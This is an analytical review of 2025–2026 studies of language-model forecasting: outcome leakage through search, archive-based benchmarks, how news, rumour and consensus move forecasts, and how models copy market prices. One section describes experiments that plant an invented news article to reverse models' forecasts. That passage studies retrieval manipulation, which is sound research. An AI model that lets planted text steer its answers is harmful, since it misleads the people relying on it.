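| | Leak | No leak |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 16 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 9 | 412 |

Only 16 of the 81 flags (20%) were correct, and the judge caught 16 of the 25 leaks (64%). Alur and colleagues applied these rates to the full set. They estimated that about 47 of its 236 flags were correct and that these were 64% of all leaks, which gives a total of about 73 leaks, or 1.65% of search results.

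The true figure is probably higher. Flagged results made up 16% of the hand-checked sample but only about 5% of the full set, so the sample overstates the share of leaks that the judge caught. A better method is to estimate the missed leaks from the unflagged results alone. The researchers checked 421 of these and found nine leaks, or 2.1%. At that rate, the 4,175 unflagged results in the full set contained about 89 leaks. Adding the 47 leaks that the judge flagged gives 136, or 3.1% of all results, so the judge caught only about a third of the leaks. Because this estimate depends on just nine missed leaks, any share from about 2% to 5% of all results is plausible.

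A low leak rate per search result can still affect many forecasts, because each forecast uses several results. When Alur and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120b in their system on 1,610 prediction-market questions, they found leaks in 17% of its searches, which affected 57% of the questions. Its Brier score of 0.108 was better than o3's 0.124 and the market price's 0.111, but the researchers rejected the score as a product of the leaks. The amount of leakage therefore depends on the model as well as the search engine, so an audit of one model can't rule out leaks in another.

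They tested how much the flagged results affected o3's ForecastBench score, which was 0.1159 before any correction. Dropping the flagged answers changed it to 0.1161, and replacing the forecast with 50% on every question with at least five flags changed it to 0.1166. The larger change, 0.0007, is less than a tenth of the 0.009 gain from search. Even if that change came entirely from the 76 market questions, it would be only about 0.005 on those questions, where search had improved the score by 0.031.

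These checks cover only the answers the judge flagged, and the judge may have missed two thirds of the leaks. If the missed leaks helped about as much as the caught ones, removing all the leaks would worsen the score by roughly 0.0006, three times the effect of dropping the flagged answers. This estimate is rough because most of the dropped answers were clean, but it suggests that most of o3's gain did not come from leaks.

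### An archive that ends at the forecast date

Wang and colleagues had a more direct way to rule out leaks. In one version of their FABENCH test, models could search only an archive of news pages and old Wikipedia articles, all from before the forecast date of 1 July 2026. Later edits by a publisher don't change the archived copy of a page, so it can't contain July's news. The archive ranks pages by matching words, using statistics from its own documents, so later events can't affect the order. BTF-2, a similar backtest, also uses stored pages but ranks them with a live Google search, so it could still have the "jan 6" problem.

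Leaked text can't explain the gain from the archive alone, which averaged 2.7 points on the Brier Index across the eight models, compared with 3.4 with full search. In Brier scores, the gain was about 0.024 with the archive and 0.031 with full search.

The other fifth could come from leaks or from useful pages that the archive lacks. Models did better by 0.9 points on average when they searched only the web than when they used the archive (95% interval 0.1 to 1.8). Web search helped most on health, technology and culture. Wang and colleagues suggest that the web has company and regulator pages that a news archive lacks, which would help with questions about product launches or drug approvals. However, those pages are also likely to be updated when the launch or approval happens, which could leak the answer.

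The language model that screens the web pages limits this risk. It is given the forecast date but not the question or the answer. It removes sidebars and live displays, then withholds the whole page if what remains contains later information or if its timing is unclear. It withheld 16% of pages in the web-only runs. When Wang and colleagues had the model repeat 3,087 reviews with more reasoning, 14 pages (0.5%) that had passed the first review failed the second for revealing later information. Both reviews used the same model, though, so both could have missed the same leaks.

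No single model performed clearly differently with full search than with the archive or the web alone, but this is limited evidence against leaks. Averaged over all models, full search beat the archive by 0.65 points on the questions they all answered, with an interval from −0.14 to 1.46. The upper end would be more than a third of the total gain from search. The difference could also understate leakage, because full search replaces up to half of the archive results with web pages, and losing a useful article on one question could cancel the gain from a leak on another.

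The archive also can't correct for how the questions were chosen. Language models wrote the questions, and some of these models had access to outcomes, particularly on geopolitics, sport, culture, health and weather. The question writers also chose which Wikipedia articles to include, so later events may have influenced that small part of the archive. But for finance and economics, which make up almost half of the questions, the writers used only sources dated before July. The archive improved the index by 4.5 points on finance and 3.7 on economics, more than on any other subject, so the overall gain doesn't depend on the questions where this problem is most likely.

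### Which gains hold up

FABENCH's archive result is the best evidence that search improves accuracy without leaks. But the archive helped much less on the March 2026 questions and made two of the six models tested there less accurate, so the result doesn't establish how much search helps in general. The live test of the AIA Forecaster also rules out outcome leaks, but its gain of 0.26 came from a small and unusual set of questions. Most of o3's gain of 0.009 in the ForecastBench backtest probably didn't come from leaks.

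That test's comparison between search services is harder to trust. Both leaks described above came from Search-A, the service with the better scores. If it leaked more than Search-B, part of its advantage of about 0.004 could come from later information. Agentic search could have a similar advantage over fixed search, because a model that makes more searches has more chances to find a leak.

GPT-4's gain of 0.020 is the least certain. El Lahib and colleagues list the test among those that relied on date filters or publication dates. The same search procedure produced no gain in ForecastBench's first round, when the outcomes did not yet exist. Leaks in GPT-4's test could explain why the results differed, but so could the questions and prompts. GPT-4's test took place within months of the events, which may have limited leaks because publishers had less time to update their pages. In the audit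 of Google, 46% of pages for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025.

Paleka and colleagues found a different leak in GPT-4's questions. At least 3.8% had resolved early, such as one about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. A model that detects the backtest can infer that the answer is yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2036. It can do this with or without search, so the leak would inflate both scores and wouldn't necessarily create a gain from search. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge they have no proof that the flaws they identify inflated the published results.

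## What the retrieved text contributes: facts, opinion and consensus

Search improves forecasts even when the retrieved text can't leak the outcome, so something in text written beforehand must be useful. It could be a decisive fact, one person's opinion, or a consensus. In the Bank of Korea example, the committee's split vote is a fact, a note from one economist predicting a rise would be an opinion, and a survey in which most economists expected a rise would be a consensus.

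A model deserves more credit for inferring a rate rise from the split vote than for repeating the survey's prediction. Some text is both a forecast and evidence. The governor's guidance about future rates, for example, is a prediction, but it is also evidence about the decision because he helps to make it.

No study appears to have directly tested how much the predictions in retrieved articles contribute, by deleting them from a fixed set of articles, keeping the facts and measuring how much accuracy falls. *AlphaBet* (2026), which describes a model trained to search and forecast, has the closest design. It gives different models the same stored articles, which separates the value of the articles from how well a model reads them. With these articles, the trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 better than the original model's, but it was already 0.035 better without any articles. The articles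 weren't sorted into fact and opinion, so the evidence on what each contributes is indirect. It suggests that decisive facts help most and that models are poor at discounting rumour and enthusiasm.

### Questions that search corrected or made worse

Wang and colleagues split the 287 FABENCH questions by whether the models' average Brier score was worse than 0.25, the score of a constant 50% forecast.

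| | 0.25 or better with search | Worse than 0.25 with search |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or better without search | 159 | 11 |
| Worse than 0.25 without search | 41 | 76 |

Search corrected the models' forecasts on 41 questions and made them wrong on 11. This count is crude because it treats a move from 0.26 to 0.24 as a correction but not a larger move from 0.24 to 0.05.

On 28 of the 76 questions that stayed worse than 0.25, no model beat a constant 50% forecast. Some of these poor scores don't reflect errors of judgment. A forecaster who gives 70% to many events, 70% of which happen, is well calibrated but still scores 0.49 on each event that doesn't happen. Better search would remove only the part of this error that comes from missing or misread information.

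Wang and colleagues read the models' research logs for eight questions to see what went right or wrong, and described four of the cases. These show how search can change a forecast, but eight questions are too few to show how often each effect occurs.

### Decisive facts

In the Korean case, the split vote and the governor's guidance outweighed the bank's long series of holds. Wang and colleagues report that in the other corrections they traced, too, the decisive evidence was already public and replaced a trend the models had been extrapolating.

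Errors in takeover forecasts also suggest that particular facts matter. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) examined the 100 worst errors of a version of GPT-4o trained to predict whether deals would go through. GPT-5 attributed 60 of them to missing, outdated or incorrect information in the prompt, 20 to a fact that the model had but underweighted, 17 to a badly judged probability and three to unforeseeable shocks. In one case, the model gave an 86% chance to a deal that failed, without the information that the bidder had offered far less than the market price. However, GPT-5 was explaining known errors, and hindsight can make a missing fact look more decisive than it was.

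A correct fact can also mislead a model that applies it to the wrong case. One FABENCH question was whether the US Mint would release a coin with Donald Trump's likeness by 15 September. The models found that a planned gold coin would take months to produce, and they applied that timeline to every Trump coin. Search lowered every model's probability, and with full search none was above 0.35. The Mint then released a $1 coin on an unannounced fast track.

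*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) describes a simpler mix-up. Four models answered 150 questions from the first seven months of 2025, with and without ten news snippets from before each question's creation date. One question was whether applications to MATS, an academic programme, would open in March. Without news, a model correctly answered yes. Most of the snippets were about the Mid-America Trucking Show, also abbreviated MATS, and with them the model answered no.

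### Rumours and predictions

Another FABENCH question was whether India's space agency would launch Gaganyaan G1, an uncrewed test flight, by 15 September. When the models searched only the news archive, none gave a launch a probability above 0.40. When they searched only the web, four of them gave it between 0.50 and 0.75. Two of these, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3, gave more weight to a launch window relayed on social media than to a newer statement from the head of the programme, who expected a launch at the end of 2026 or later. The agency did not launch by the deadline.

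Wang and colleagues suggest that the models respond more to how specific a report is than to who issued it and when. When the models had both the archive and the web, only two still scored above 0.30, so the extra source helped here. But the models did not generally pick out the better source. Across 1,308 forecasts, using both sources scored better than either one alone in 32% of cases and worse than either in another 32%. A third run with no new information would give about the same split.

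Karkar and Chopra describe a similar mistake about American tariffs on China. A model correctly answered, with a confidence of 0.85, that tariffs would not be above 150% at the end of June. After reading headlines from April and May that called such a rise likely, it switched to yes with a confidence of 0.65. Yes would have been correct only if the government had acted by the deadline, and the headlines described only a possibility.

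The example of giving too much weight to recent news is less convincing. Reports of record highs and analysts' upgrades raised a model's probability that the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on 13 June from 0.34 to 0.54. The index was not above that level, but either forecast could have been reasonable, and one outcome can't show which was better.

*The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) gives more systematic evidence, though only for small, older models. On 500 market questions from ForecastBench, ordinary news search worsened the Brier score of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.159 to 0.250. Its average forecast rose from 33% to 49%, although only 15% of the events happened. The news still contained some useful information, because the model became slightly better at giving higher probabilities to events that happened than to those that didn't. It seems to have treated coverage of a possible event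 as evidence that the event would occur. With fewer articles and instructions to consider how often such events happen and to discount speculation, it scored 0.184, still worse than without search.

In a test of whether the publisher mattered, invented articles moved the forecast by the same amount, about 21 percentage points, whether the label named a major news agency or an obscure site. A person would normally trust the news agency more.

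More updates about the same event don't necessarily help. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) gave small models either the latest news item or the whole series. The models that received the whole series did not consistently revise their forecasts more like human forecasters did.

### When the consensus is wrong

Before Disney released its live-action *Moana*, FABENCH included a question on whether the film would take more than $56.6 million on its opening weekend. Search returned industry forecasts well above that figure. Some models also found pessimistic forecasts but treated them as unlikely extremes. The film took $43.1 million, less than any published forecast.

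The models gave probabilities between 0.72 and 0.99 in every setting, including without search, so search did not cause this error. The search results gave no good reason to revise these probabilities, because the published forecasts were wrong too.

Following a consensus that is usually right can still be sensible, but the model will then share its occasional large errors.

In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four models forecast the tournament's 104 matches about as well as a bookmaker, and all four lost money when they bet against its odds. They also got the same eight matches wrong. They may have relied on the same information, but if those results were upsets, four independent forecasters would also have missed them.

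FABENCH's counts don't show how many of the 41 corrections came from consensus. An article about a central bank often reports both the committee's vote and what economists expect, so even a detailed research log may not show which one changed the forecast.

### When the archive covers the event

If decisive facts drive the gain, search should help most when people have already discussed the relevant details. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine open models on 216 resolved Polymarket questions. The models could search only Reddit posts from before the forecast date, in an archive ending in January 2026.

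Search improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models and lowered the average over all nine from 0.268 to 0.238. Some of this gain came from less extreme forecasts. Llama-3.1-8B changed more answers from right to wrong (91) than from wrong to right (64), but its Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.230 because its wrong answers were less confident.

The next table shows how the share of correct answers changed, depending on how strong the evidence in the archive was.

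| Evidence in the archive | Median change across nine models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Strong | +14 |
| Weak | +2 |
| None | −1 |

The pattern is consistent with search helping when it finds relevant facts. But each model rated its own evidence as it searched, so "strong" partly means that the model found the posts convincing. The groups also contain different questions for different models. One model found strong evidence on 20 questions and another on 100.

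The choice of questions is a bigger problem. Ye and colleagues checked what Reddit users had posted before each market closed and kept only markets where the posts strongly supported the side that eventually won. Suppose Reddit posts strongly favour one side in 100 markets, and that side wins in 70 of them. This rule would discard the other 30, so the side Reddit favoured would win in every market that remained. Wang and colleagues object that the resulting set favours questions the archive already answers. The 14-point gain therefore probably overstates how much strong coverage would help on an ordinary set of questions.

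The same selection makes the cases where search hurt more striking. For each topic, Ye and colleagues pooled eight models and subtracted the number of right answers that search made wrong from the number of wrong answers it corrected. The result for entertainment was −31. Nearly all of the entertainment questions asked whether a particular song would top the Billboard chart, and nearly all resolved no. The models usually gave the song a low chance without search, but when they searched, they found fans' excitement and counted it as evidence that the song would reach number one.

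Search did better on sports (+16) and awards (+12), where Reddit users had discussed concrete details in the weeks before the result. Ye and colleagues note that a model could then find the answer in the right discussion, so some of these outcomes may have been nearly settled by the forecast date.

### Geopolitics and other subjects

The three tests that report results by subject use different measures, but the directions of their results can be compared. The first column gives the average gain from full search in FABENCH, in index points. The second gives the change in the percentage of correct answers when the four models in Karkar and Chopra's test received news snippets. The third gives the net number of answers that searching Reddit corrected.

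| Subject | FABENCH, full search | News snippets | Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | +4.3 | +12 | +7 |
| Sports | +0.6 | +7 | +16 |
| Politics | +2.1 | +1 | −7 |
| Technology | +6.3 | −10 | −5 |
| Culture and entertainment | +5.4 | −14 | −31 |
| Geopolitics | −0.7 | −5 | – |

The second column is based on correct answers because at least some of the Brier scores that Karkar and Chopra report can't be right. Without news, GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly but had a Brier score of 0.40. If it had given each of its answers a probability of at least 50%, its score could have been at most 0.34 (0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1). In some cases, the researchers may have treated a model's confidence in "no" as its probability of "yes".

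Geopolitics is the only subject in which neither FABENCH nor the snippets test found a gain. With the archive alone, FABENCH's models lost an average of 2.3 points on it. Wang and colleagues suspect that coverage before the forecast date was mostly commentary and competing predictions about unresolved situations. This would fit the idea that opinion helps less than facts, but they did not sort the articles to check.

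The evidence for a loss is also weak. FABENCH has only 15 geopolitics questions, so one or two unexpected outcomes could change the result. In the snippets test, the drop from 85% to 80% correct is a difference of five answers out of 100, and the high starting score left little room for improvement.

Search improved accuracy on technology and culture questions in FABENCH but reduced it in the other two tests. The type of source may explain some of this difference. FABENCH's full search could reach company and industry pages, while the other two tests offered ten short snippets or Reddit posts. When FABENCH's search was limited to the news archive, the gain was only 3.5 points on technology and 1.7 on culture.

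The effect of news also depends on the model. Of the four models that Karkar and Chopra tested, GPT-5 improved overall with news, from 63% to 66% correct, and did not lose accuracy on any subject. The other three got worse overall. Rumour and hype may therefore mislead current models less than results for older models suggest, although the Gaganyaan case shows that recent models can make the same mistake.

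Search can cause large errors even in a subject where it helps on average. Finance had one of the larger gains from search in FABENCH, yet it accounts for seven of the 11 questions on which search misled the models. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which tested models on live markets, also found that the effect of news and market data varied by subject and that extra information sometimes made a forecast worse.

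### How far one article can move a forecast

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, measured how heavily recent models, such as GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, depend on what they read. They gave the models four genuine passages and an invented news article reporting an event that favoured one outcome. Among forecasts that had originally pointed the other way, the article reversed 82% on stock questions and 74% on prediction-market questions.

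The invented article changed 64% of decisions on stocks and 52% on prediction markets. A genuine article in the same position changed about a fifth of decisions, and a second run without the invented article reversed only 17% of the stock forecasts. So the models responded mainly to what the article reported. The comparison doesn't show that false news is more persuasive than true news, because only the invented articles were written to bear on the question.

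The effect on accuracy depended almost entirely on whether the article pointed the right way.

| Stock questions | Correct before the article | Correct after the article |
|---|---|---|
| Article pointed the wrong way | 50% | 15% |
| Article pointed the right way | 46% | 86% |
| All questions | 48% | 52% |

The overall change is small enough to be due to chance. The forecasts became about as accurate as the article, which was right roughly half the time. Real news can raise accuracy in the same way when it points in the right direction more often than the model's first guess does.

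Reading more widely reduced the dependence on one article. In a rebuilt version of the AIA Forecaster, each copy of the model read about 22 passages instead of five, and the invented article reversed 54% of opposing forecasts, compared with 80% for a single search with the same models and questions. The effect was also weaker for more distant events. In a separate test on ForecastBench stock questions, a single-search system reversed 72% of opposing forecasts for events seven days ahead and 54% for events 30 days ahead.

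The models were poor at checking what they read. When Zhang and Stadie showed them each article separately and asked whether it was invented, they flagged 98% of the invented articles but also 46% of the genuine ones. When two invented articles pointed in opposite directions, 83% of the models' explanations mentioned the conflict, but none expressed uncertainty about which way the outcome would go. If models handle competing commentary the same way, that could help explain why search helped so little with geopolitical questions. But these articles reported conflicting events, and nobody has run the same test with conflicting opinions about agreed facts.

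## What happens when the model is shown the crowd's forecast

Models become much more accurate on market questions when they see the crowd forecast, but most would do better still if they submitted it unchanged. The crowd forecast is already a probability that a model can copy, whereas a model has to work out a probability from the evidence in a news article.

### The same models with and without the crowd forecast

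ForecastBench allows a direct test because its organisers, Karger and colleagues, run their own models on the same questions with and without the freeze value. The table gives Brier scores for the market questions in the larger set from the first round, in July 2024. The organisers used the scratchpad prompt in both versions and gave the models no news.

| Model | Without crowd forecast | With crowd forecast | Improvement |
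|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.114 | 0.069 | 0.045 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.120 | 0.078 | 0.042 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.115 | 0.080 | 0.035 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.128 | 0.106 | 0.022 |

Four other models improved by 0.018 to 0.029. The crowd forecast on the day forecasts were due scored 0.048, better than any model shown the older crowd forecast.

These figures flatter the crowd and any model that follows it, because Karger and colleagues scored unresolved questions against the latest crowd forecast.

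Dominus avoided this problem in the August 2026 reanalysis by using only resolved questions. The reanalysis, which links to its code, compares 2,916 matched pairs of forecasts from 30 runs of ForecastBench's own models. The two forecasts in each pair answer the same question, one with the price in the prompt and one without. The table shows each version's median index and the equivalent Brier score.

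| Forecast | Brier Index | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Model without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| Model with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| The same price, submitted unchanged | 70.9 | 0.085 |

Showing the model the market price improved accuracy in 29 of the 30 runs. The Brier score fell by 0.133, more than four times the average improvement from news search on FABENCH (0.031), although the two tests used different questions.

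These models had no access to news, so some of that gain came from the information in the price about events since their training cutoff, rather than from the crowd's judgment. Many of the questions were nearly settled, as anyone following the news would have known, but without the price the models did little better than answering 50% every time. The experiment therefore shows how much a price helps a model that cannot search.

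The models without the price also look much worse here than in the first round, when the four in the first table scored about 0.12. The scoring of unresolved questions explains part of this. The larger set's questions about pairs of events also asked for the probability of each of four combinations. Exactly one combination happens, so a forecaster who knows nothing and gives each 25% scores 0.19 instead of 0.25.

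### How a model loses accuracy by adjusting a good number

With the price in the prompt, the models' score was 0.017 worse than the price's own. Suppose the price is m, the model submits m + d, and the outcome o is 1 or 0. The model's score minus the price's score is

(m + d − o)² − (m − o)² = d² − 2d(o − m).

The first term raises the total whenever the model adjusts the price. The second term lowers it only when the adjustment is towards the outcome. If the price is well calibrated and the model has no information that the traders lack, the second term averages zero and the adjustment worsens the expected score by d². For example, raising a forecast from a market price of 10% to 30% worsens the expected score from 0.09 to 0.13. Uninformed adjustments of about 13 percentage points would explain the whole gap of 0.017.

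A model can also adjust in the right direction but become less accurate by moving too far. If the price is 10% and the true chance is 20%, moving to 25% improves the expected score, but moving to 40% worsens it. The score improves only if the model moves less than twice the distance from the price to the true chance, which here means stopping short of 30%.

The models' tendency to avoid extreme probabilities probably causes some of the loss in accuracy, because many market prices are extreme for good reason. If an event's true probability is 2%, a model that raises a market price of 2% to 15% worsens its expected Brier score by 0.017. The overall scores don't show which adjustments did the most harm.

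People may make the same mistake. Karger and colleagues also surveyed 500 members of the public, who saw the freeze value with each market question. Their median forecast scored 0.089, compared with 0.073 for the crowd forecast on the due date. Part of that difference comes from scoring unresolved questions against the crowd, and part may come from the due-date forecast being newer than the one people saw.

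### Revising a forecast after seeing the human median

The ForecastBench models were given the crowd's forecast before they made their own. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) instead had GPT-4 and Claude 2 make a forecast first and revise it after being shown the crowd's. They used 31 questions from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024, such as whether Bitcoin would reach $40,000 before the new year.

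Each model gave a range of probabilities, and the researchers scored the midpoint. They then told the model the median forecast of the people in the tournament and asked it to revise its answer if appropriate. In the prompt, they explained that individuals rarely beat the crowd, but warned against relying on the crowd too much or too little. They repeated this three times per question with each model.

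| Model | First forecast | Revised forecast | Plain average of model and human forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Claude 2 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Both models' forecasts became more accurate after they were shown the human median, and the models changed their forecasts more when their first forecast was further from that median (correlations of 0.88 and 0.87). But averaging a model's first forecast with the human median was slightly more accurate than using the model's own revised forecast.

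The difference between revising and averaging is only about 0.01. Schoenegger and colleagues found it statistically significant for both models, but their test appears to treat the three runs on each question as independent. With only 31 questions, the evidence is weaker than p-values of 0.011 and 0.001 would normally indicate. They also don't report how the human median scored alone, so the models might have done better still by copying it.

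Plain averaging works well when the two forecasts are about equally accurate, but on ForecastBench the price was far more accurate than the models' own forecasts. If the models' disagreements with the price contained no useful information, an equal average would have scored about 0.122, worse than the 0.102 that the models achieved. Under the same assumption, a model would score 0.102 by giving its own forecast about a third of the weight and the price the rest, and it would score best by copying the price.

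### Evidence that models copy

Some models almost copy the crowd's forecast. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was the most accurate language model on ForecastBench's Tournament leaderboard in October 2025. Bastani and colleagues, who help run ForecastBench, found that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point.

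The correlation alone is weak evidence of copying, because a model that halved every price would also have a correlation of 1. The exact matches and small distances are more convincing. GPT-4.5 also had no news or search tools in these runs, so the price in the prompt is the obvious source of its numbers.

Copying the market price made models' progress harder to see. On market questions, the best models improved by 0.015 Brier points a year when they had the price and by 0.036 when they didn't. If a model already follows the price closely, better reasoning barely changes its score unless it helps the model find the price's errors. This may be why GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, still ranked above several newer models on these questions in October.

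It is harder to tell where the forecasts come from when outside teams submit the systems. Dominus counted a forecast as a copy if it was within half a percentage point of a market price. By that measure, one anonymous entry near the top of the leaderboard matched the price on 67% of its forecasts and another on 58%. Of 531 sets of forecasts, 77 had a correlation above 0.95 with the price, including nine above 0.99.

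As Dominus acknowledges, this resemblance doesn't prove copying. The teams don't publish their prompts, and their systems could have used the freeze value, looked up a newer price, or reached a similar number independently. Independent forecasts can easily match the price when a question is nearly settled. For example, a forecaster who knows that an event is very unlikely may say 1% without having seen that the price is also 1%.

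### The score for submitting the price

It is more useful to compare a forecaster's score with the score for copying the crowd's forecast, which can be calculated from the way ForecastBench scores market questions on its Tournament leaderboard. For each question, ForecastBench subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the due date from the forecaster's Brier score. It averages these differences and adds the average Brier score of the due-date price across all market questions, which was 0.0769 on 11 August 2026. It then converts the result to the Brier Index.

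A forecaster who submits the due-date price has an average difference of zero, so the index is 100 × (1 − √0.0769), or 72.3. The older price in the prompt had a Brier score 0.0076 worse, so submitting it gives an index of 100 × (1 − √0.0845), or 70.9. The table compares these scores with those of the superforecasters and of the AI system that ranked above them, built by the company Cassi AI.

| Forecast | Average difference from due-date price | Adjusted Brier score | Brier Index |
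|---|---|---|---|
| Price shown in the prompt | +0.0076 | 0.0845 | 70.9 |
| Price on the due date | 0 | 0.0769 | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' median | −0.0173 | 0.0596 | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | −0.0220 | 0.0549 | 76.6 |

On market questions, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard were no more accurate than a program that copied the market price from the prompt. These entries may still have contained some independent insight, but not enough to make up for the adjustments that made their forecasts less accurate.

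The test that found 442 of 527 forecasters significantly worse than the market used the due-date price, which was not in the prompt, although Dominus introduces the result as a comparison with the price forecasters were shown. A forecaster that copied the older price exactly would be expected to score 0.0076 worse than the due-date price, and over enough questions that gap could be statistically significant. The result therefore shows that most entries did not match an up-to-date market price. The count of 204 is better evidence that they also failed to improve on the price they were shown.

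No forecaster beat the due-date price after Dominus corrected for multiple tests. The correction is necessary because some of the hundreds of forecasters will look better than the market by luck. Dominus used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep the share of false discoveries below 5%.

However, the correction makes it hard to detect a single good forecaster. Among 527 tests, a lone success would need a p-value below about 0.0001. If a system's score were as uncertain as Cassi's, it would have to beat the market price by about 0.033 to reach that level, which corresponds to an index of around 79. So the result doesn't rule out systems with a smaller but real advantage over the market.

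Without the correction, both Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) did significantly better than the price. Dominus considers these tests fair because other people had singled out both forecasters in July, before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who have been ForecastBench's human benchmark from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, which attracted attention because it had already scored well, probably on many of the same questions.

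Copying the market price alone cannot explain a score above 72.3. Cassi's system may have found information that traders missed, or it may have been lucky. It could also have used a better price from another platform, since one market on an event may have much more trading than another.

### Measuring what a forecast adds to the price

Subtracting the market's score gives the leaderboard a useful reference point, but it doesn't separate models that copy the market from those that forecast independently, because the two still tie if they are equally accurate on the same questions. In *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, Vaticinus Research (2026) instead predicted outcomes from the price alone, then from the price and a model's forecast together, and measured how much adding the forecast improved the fit to the actual results.

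Over 25 ForecastBench rounds, from July 2024 to May 2026, adding a model's forecast improved the fit by about 0.001 nats (natural-log units), which is like raising the probability given to the actual outcome from 80% to 80.1%. Adding superforecasters' forecasts in the July 2024 round improved it by about 0.09 nats, which is like going from 80% to 87.5%. The models' contribution did not grow over the two years, even though newer models replaced older ones.

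The contrast with people is less certain than it looks from these figures, because it depends on one round and 23 superforecasters. They had up to nine days to forecast after ForecastBench recorded the freeze value. If Vaticinus Research used that value as its price, as its description implies, some of what the superforecasters added could have come from later news. The main result for models also covers ForecastBench's own runs, which had at most a fixed news search. Outside systems with research tools did somewhat better, although the preprint calls that evidence fragile. Vaticinus Research also develops forecasting systems.

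### The parity dispute of July 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (16 July 2026) reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the overall score. Alur and colleagues had made a similar claim for the AIA Forecaster in 2025. The new result was that a system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. The Institute considers these questions a better test of human-like judgment because they often concern one-off events.

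The Institute's evidence for parity is that it found no statistically significant difference. Cassi's p-value was 0.41, so a gap at least as large as the one observed would be common if the two forecasters were equally accurate. The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems were between 0.14 and 0.16. A large p-value can mean that two forecasters are equally good or that there isn't enough data to tell them apart.

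On market questions, Cassi led the superforecasters by 0.0047. Combining the uncertainty that Dominus reports for each score gives a 95% interval of about ±0.024 around that lead, so Cassi could be clearly better than the superforecasters or clearly worse.

The Institute acknowledged several of these limits. It had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relied on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time. It also warned that the results could change as more questions resolved, and that they were more consistent with AI matching superforecasters than with AI beating them. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

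Some later accounts dropped these qualifications. In November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* said that AI forecasters now "equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions and gave ForecastBench as an example. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, was more careful and compared recent tournament results to exhibition matches.

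The main reply came on 24 July from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the answer. Its *Not So Fast* objected that the Institute was comparing improving AI systems with people who had forecast once, two years earlier. The criticism is fair, because the latest systems and the superforecasters have no questions in common. Also, only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August 2026.

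Good Judgment also described the superforecasters as working largely alone, but Karger and colleagues report that they let them see each other's forecasts and discuss the questions about halfway through the nine-day exercise. This is still less than the continuous updating that Good Judgment considers essential.

The published scores can exaggerate the superforecasters' decline. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* put them at 80.3 on market questions and the best AI system at 75.8. By August, their index had fallen to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts and their advantage over the market price was still 0.0173. The index fell because newly resolved questions were harder for the market, which raised the average Brier score that ForecastBench adds to everyone's result. The comparison with the leading AI system changed because Cassi's new system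 joined the leaderboard.

Good Judgment also objected that some market questions are really about data. One asked whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster can largely answer from climate records. If there are many such questions, a lead on the market half is weaker evidence of good judgment than the Institute suggests.

Good Judgment also pointed out that Metaculus' professional forecasters had beaten AI systems by a large margin. That was true in 2025, but the lead has since almost disappeared. According to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the professionals led a team of the ten best bots by an average of 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer. The summer difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.935).

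### How much the crowd forecast matters to the parity claim

Good Judgment's most relevant objection is that the Institute left "entirely unexplored" whether the leading systems forecast independently or mostly repackage market prices. Good Judgment also cited a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system relied heavily on market data.

Dataset questions have no crowd forecast, so this concern doesn't apply to them. Seventeen AI submissions ranked above the superforecasters on these questions in the Institute's preliminary results.

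*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds), which the Institute had published in January 2026, described how an earlier version of Cassi used market prices. The system researched each question and combined forecasts from several models. On questions from forecasting platforms, it then compared the combined forecast with the market price. If the two differed significantly, a language model reviewed the forecast and could change it.

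This last step improved Cassi's Brier score by nearly 0.01. If that figure refers to the overall score, the gain on market questions was nearly 0.02, because those questions count for half of the overall score. That gain would be about four times Cassi's later lead over the superforecasters on market questions. The Institute's July post describes the newer system as similar but doesn't mention this step. If the newer system still uses the step and gains as much from it, removing it would put Cassi below the superforecasters on market questions.

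But that comparison would be unfair, because the superforecasters also had the market price. The survey form showed the latest crowd forecast below each market question, and one superforecaster explained an answer by writing, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

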